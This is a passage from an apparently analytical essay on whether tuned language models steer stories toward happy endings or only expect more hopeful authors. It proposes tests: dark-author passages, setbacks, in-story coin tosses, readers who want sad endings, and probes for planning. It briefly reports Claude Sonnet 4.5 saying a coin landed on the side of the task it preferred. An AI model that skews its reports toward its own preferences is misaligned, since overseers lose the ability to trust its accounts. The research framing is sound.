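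Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately caused such a loss. They trained three models to favour one side of everyday questions about values, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. With SFT, which trains by imitation, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when the prompt described that side and told them to follow it. The same decline occurred with DPO and RLHF, so resistance to contrary evidence is not by itself a sign that a model pursues an outcome.

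They then tested whether the models failed to identify the requested answer or identified it but gave a different one. In most failures, the model could no longer tell which of the two answers expressed the requested view. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default in place. Researchers could run the same check on stories by showing a tuned model the bleak passage and two endings, and asking which ending the passage's author wrote. If the model picks the empty boat but writes the reunion when it continues the story, a failure to recognise the author is a less likely explanation for the reunion.

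Tuned models do revise their expectations in some settings. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The same model then processed these sentences as the Assistant, without the instruction to play the character. The early words were much less expected than they should have been, and the surprise fell as the sentence went on. G. interprets this as the model starting with the expectation that the Assistant is writing and gradually moving away from it. Any predictor that adapts to an unfamiliar style would show some decline, so the result is better evidence that the model updates than that it starts from the Assistant.

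### A tilt is not yet an agent

Even a clear tilt toward positive endings would not show that a model chooses its words for the ending they lead to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper motivates this definition with the example of a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. The rock isn't trying to block the pipe, and it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

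Their main example is a mouse on ice, with cheese to its right 90 per cent of the time and to its left otherwise. The mouse goes where it intends 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way 25 per cent of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of this, it will start going left if it is an agent but not if it merely has a habit of turning right.

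The same idea works in Ruth's story. In one version, the opening explains that the coast road will get her to the harbour before her brother sails again, while the moor road is flooded and will make her late. A second version swaps the two roads. If the model writes "coast road" in both, it favours that wording regardless of the outcome, but if it switches roads between versions, it is responding to whether Ruth will arrive in time.

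A predicted author would also switch roads when their outcomes are swapped, because human authors choose roads for the sake of the plot. The swap is therefore more informative after a long bleak passage, where a dark author should send Ruth down whichever road makes her late. If the tuned model still chooses the road to the reunion in both versions, its choice depends on the consequences but not on the author, which would be much better evidence of steering than a positive tilt alone.

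Kenton and colleagues would not usually call a trained network an agent, because after training its behaviour does not adapt when its actions have different effects. They count the training process as an agent instead, since training in a different environment would produce different behaviour. Ziegler and colleagues showed this by accident when a sign error flipped the reward and the same process produced a model with the opposite behaviour. The proposed road test extends the definition, on the assumption that a prompt can inform a language model of changed consequences much as words can inform a person.

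A model trained by SFT on stories that labellers rated highly could also pass the extended test. It could learn to choose the right road in both versions by imitating the selected stories, even though the labellers, not the network, supplied the goal. Behaviour can show that a model's choices depend on an ending, but finding where that dependence came from requires the training history or a look inside the network.

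### A longer passage by a dark author

The tests below are proposals inferred from the formulas, except where a named study ran something similar.

The most direct test repeats the 21 against 50 per cent example with real text. Researchers would choose openings that leave the ending uncertain, then add passages that reveal a bleak writer without changing the plot. A description of diesel and old rope would work, but news of a drowning would not, because it would make a reunion less likely whoever the author was.

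Researchers could use the base model to measure how strongly a passage points to a dark author. They would record the passage's probability when it follows several stories by hopeful authors, and again when it follows several by dark authors. The second probability divided by the first estimates the strength of the evidence. Over 300 tokens, a ratio of 1,000 requires each token to be only 2.3 per cent more probable on average after the dark stories.

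The base and tuned models would then continue the same bare text, and readers who did not know which model wrote an ending would mark it as good or bad. With 100 continuations from each model, the margin of error on a rate is at most about ten percentage points. The plot would show the tuned model's odds of a happy ending divided by the base model's. In the example, a shifted prior makes this ratio fall from 4 to 3.2, 1.3 and 1.03 as the evidence rises from none to 1,000 to 1, while a tilt keeps it at 4.

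A second run in the chat format would show how much of any effect appears only when the Assistant is answering a request.

### A setback in the middle of the story

A setback changes both what can happen in the plot and who seems to be writing it. Suppose the experimenter adds the sentence "There was nobody aboard," and the base model's chance of a reunion falls to 10 per cent, with hopeful authors recovering from this point 15 per cent of the time and dark authors 5 per cent. If tuning changed only the model's expectation of who is writing, its chance of a reunion could not exceed 15 per cent, however strongly it favoured hopeful authors. If tuning instead steered the outcome with a tilt of 4, multiplying the odds of a reunion by 4, the chance would be 31 per cent.

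The way a story returns to a happy ending also helps distinguish the two explanations. If the model has come to expect a more hopeful author, it should more often rescue the plot in the ways hopeful authors usually do. A strongly steered model should also use methods that hardly any author uses, such as starting a new story after a section break, when the usual ones are unavailable. Several setbacks in a row would make the difference clearer. Under a changed expectation, each setback should lead the model to expect a darker author, whereas steering would favor happy endings by the same factor after every setback.

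The closest published example is in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a paper on training models to retell a story after a change in its premise. In the original story, Kimmy flies to Paris with her classmates and enjoys the sights. In the changed version, her plane crashes over the ocean and kills everyone. In the human-written new ending, her parents plan her funeral. In one ending by an OLMo model, she never sees Paris, and in another, searchers find the wreckage on the seabed. Nobody comes back to life, which counts against outcome steering as strong as the wedding-party model's.

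One of the printed endings offers some consolation with the line "Her story inspired many." A weak preference for good outcomes would produce roughly this when the plot rules out a happy ending, but many human obituaries contain the same phrase. The example is a poor test of milder steering because a crash without survivors leaves almost no route to a good outcome. A better test would use a setback that a third of human authors would reverse, and readers should grade the endings on a scale that allows for consolation.

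### Chance events that do not concern the Assistant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the coin landed on the side assigned to the task it preferred, but the Assistant was about to carry out that task. A coin toss inside a story avoids this complication. For example, Ruth's brother and his skipper might toss for the last place in a life raft. The outcome would matter a great deal to the characters but to nobody else, because the story is plain text with no user, request or Assistant.

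If the base model's continuations end well 90 per cent of the time when the brother wins the toss and 20 per cent when he loses, a tilt of 4 toward good endings would make him win about 70 per cent of the time. A preference that applies only to what the Assistant must do next would not change the odds of the toss. Half the versions should give the brother heads and half tails, to cancel any bias toward writing "heads". Another set, in which the coin decides something trivial, would measure that bias.

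Novelists don't decide coin tosses at random, and hopeful ones may favour happy results. The tuned model should therefore be compared with the rate at which the base model lets the brother win the toss after a long passage by a hopeful author, not with 50 per cent. A changed expectation of who is writing could raise the tuned model's rate to about that level but not above it.

The experimenter can then write the losing result into the text and let the model continue. If the tuned model steers outcomes, more of its stories than the base model's should recover from the loss, perhaps because the raft turns out to have room. A hopeful author might also write such a recovery, so this part also works best with a bleak narrator.

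### A reader who wants a sad ending

A model might favour happy endings as such, or it might favour whatever it expects its reader to like. Both tendencies produce the same stories as long as most readers like happy endings, so a test has to tell them apart.

A direct request for a tragedy, like those Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4, cannot distinguish outcome steering from a changed expectation of who is writing, because the model could comply under either explanation. An indirect cue would be better. The prompt could mention that the story is for a reader whose favourite novels all end in loss, or for a prize whose last ten winners were tragedies, and leave the plot to the model.

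If the model switches to sad endings for a reader who prefers them, it may be trying to please the reader, or it may be predicting what a human author would write, since human authors write for their audience. If it keeps writing reunions even though it can state what the reader would prefer, neither explanation fits well. Only this second result would be strong evidence that the model prefers happy endings themselves.

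The cue also changes which endings earn approval, much as moving the cheese in a maze changes which path leads a mouse to it. A model that seeks approval should change its ending when a different ending earns approval. A model that aims for happy endings should change the plot only when the existing plot no longer leads to a happy ending.

### Signs of planning

Behavioural tests cannot show how a model reaches an ending. It might represent that ending early and write towards it, or produce one likely sentence after another until the story gets there. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much of a story's future is detectable inside a model before the model writes it.

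They gave the request "Write a long story" to four open tuned models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, one each from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and collected 500 stories from each model. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, marked the main events, 23,355 in all or about 12 per story. It labelled each event by whether it changed something within a character, a relationship between characters, or the outside world, and an event could have more than one label. Three people checked the events in 30 of the OLMo stories, and a majority accepted 92 per cent of them.

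The researchers saved the models' internal states as the models wrote. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from those states the labels of events that had not yet begun. In all four models, the probes predicted labels better than chance for at least the next four events.

That result alone does not show that the internal states contain more information than the text. A reader who has seen Ruth climb aboard can also guess that her feelings are about to change. Jung and colleagues therefore trained similar classifiers on numerical summaries of the text so far, made by a separate model with no access to the internal states. In all four models, the probes beat both main text-only predictors for the next event but had no reliable advantage for later events.

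A story has about 12 events, so at the midpoint its ending is usually about six events away. The experiment gives no evidence that the states at that point contain more about the ending than the story already suggests. It does not rule this out, because other probes might find more and a label such as "something changed in the outside world" fits both a rescue and a drowning. The study did not examine happy endings or base models.

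Jung and colleagues avoid calling their result planning, which would mean that the model computes something now because it will be useful later. The model may instead hold information that helps with the current word and happens to predict later ones. The researchers pushed OLMo's internal state in the direction that predicted changes in relationships. At one strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 24. The direction therefore affects the plot, but they pushed at every step of the story, so the effect does not show that the model uses this information to prepare for an event. The same method gave no control over Gemma's stories.

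With a few changes, their method would work for studying happy endings. The probes would predict whether a story ends well, the base and tuned models would continue the same openings, and the text-only predictors would remain as a control. A stricter standard, which Jung and colleagues credit to Hanna and Ameisen, requires that changing the internal state alter both the future event and the text that prepares for it. If reducing the signal for a reunion removed both the reunion and the borrowed coat that sets it up several paragraphs earlier, that would be good evidence of a plan.

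The plan could still be that of an author the model is simulating. To distinguish outcome steering from a changed expectation of who is writing, researchers would need to know whether the signal persists when the text suggests a different kind of writer. The probe is therefore more useful alongside a bleak passage or a setback than by itself.

### The earlier cases against the tests

The table compares these tests with the experiments from earlier sections and the two story studies introduced in this one. The last column contains inferences from the formulas, most of which the researchers do not draw.

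| Case | Nearest test | Run or approximated | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues' smiling continuations | None | Not run; 24 tokens rarely reach an ending | A tilt, given how the training worked |
| The wedding-party model | Setback | Approximated; openings varied, but no counts survive | A very strong tilt |
| text-davinci-002's lawyer story, restarted later on | Setback | Approximated; no happy ending at stake | Neither, since an older base model behaved similarly |
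| Tian and colleagues' requests for sad arcs | Reader who wants a sad ending | Approximated with a direct instruction | Neither, but it rules out a very strong tilt |
| Hamilton's descriptions of the author | Evidence about the author | Approximated with a short description | A stubborn prior, weakly |
| Wu and colleagues' named book reviewers | Evidence about the author | Approximated with reviews | Some updating in Llama-2-chat, little in GPT-4 |
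| Chakrabarty and colleagues' 20 excerpts in the prompt | Evidence about the author | Approximated; the prompt fixed the plot | A stubborn prior or a lack of skill |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues' fine-tuning on one author | None | Not run; the training changed the model | Neither |
| Li and colleagues' longer openings | Dark author | Approximated; human prose, but emotions instead of endings | A stubborn prior or a tilt |
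| Li and colleagues' three story sources | Evidence about the author | Approximated with emotions and style | A narrower range of authors |
| Marks and colleagues' coin toss | Chance event | Run in a chat, with dangerous tasks at stake | More than plain prediction, but not one account |
| Kimmy's plane crash in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* | Setback | Approximated; the crash left no survivors | Evidence against a very strong tilt |
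| Jung and colleagues' probes | Planning | Approximated; kinds of event, no base model | Neither |
| *StoryScope*, *Spoiler Alert*, gpt-4o-mini's national stories and the lighthouse study | None | Not run | Neither |

Half of the approximated tests concern evidence about the author, and in most of those, tuned models responded weakly to that evidence. This result is a poor fit for a prior that updates as quickly as the one in the 21 per cent example, but it is consistent with either a prior that updates slowly or a tilt. None of those experiments measured how stories end.

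The OLMo experiment allows a rough check for a tilt, which should multiply the odds by the same factor for every kind of story. Li and colleagues report figures for tense sentences (those of conflict, surprise or curiosity), so the check treats calm sentences as the favoured outcome. Tuning cut the odds of a tense sentence by a factor of about 15 when OLMo continued stories from *The New Yorker*, 3.4 for Tell Me a Story and 2.4 for StoryStar. A model that has settled on one tone would produce such different factors, because it has further to move from some sources than from others, whereas a constant tilt would not. The largest factor partly reflects the base model's doubtful *New Yorker* text, but the other two also differ.

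Gemma's factors are much closer together, at about 2.5, 2.4 and 2.7, as expected if the change is a tilt. This is only weak evidence for a tilt, because Gemma's base model wrote a similar share of tense sentences for all three sources, between 47 and 55 per cent, so almost any uniform change would give similar factors. Openings that ranged from a comedy to a ghost story would make the calculation a proper test, because the base model's rates would differ much more.
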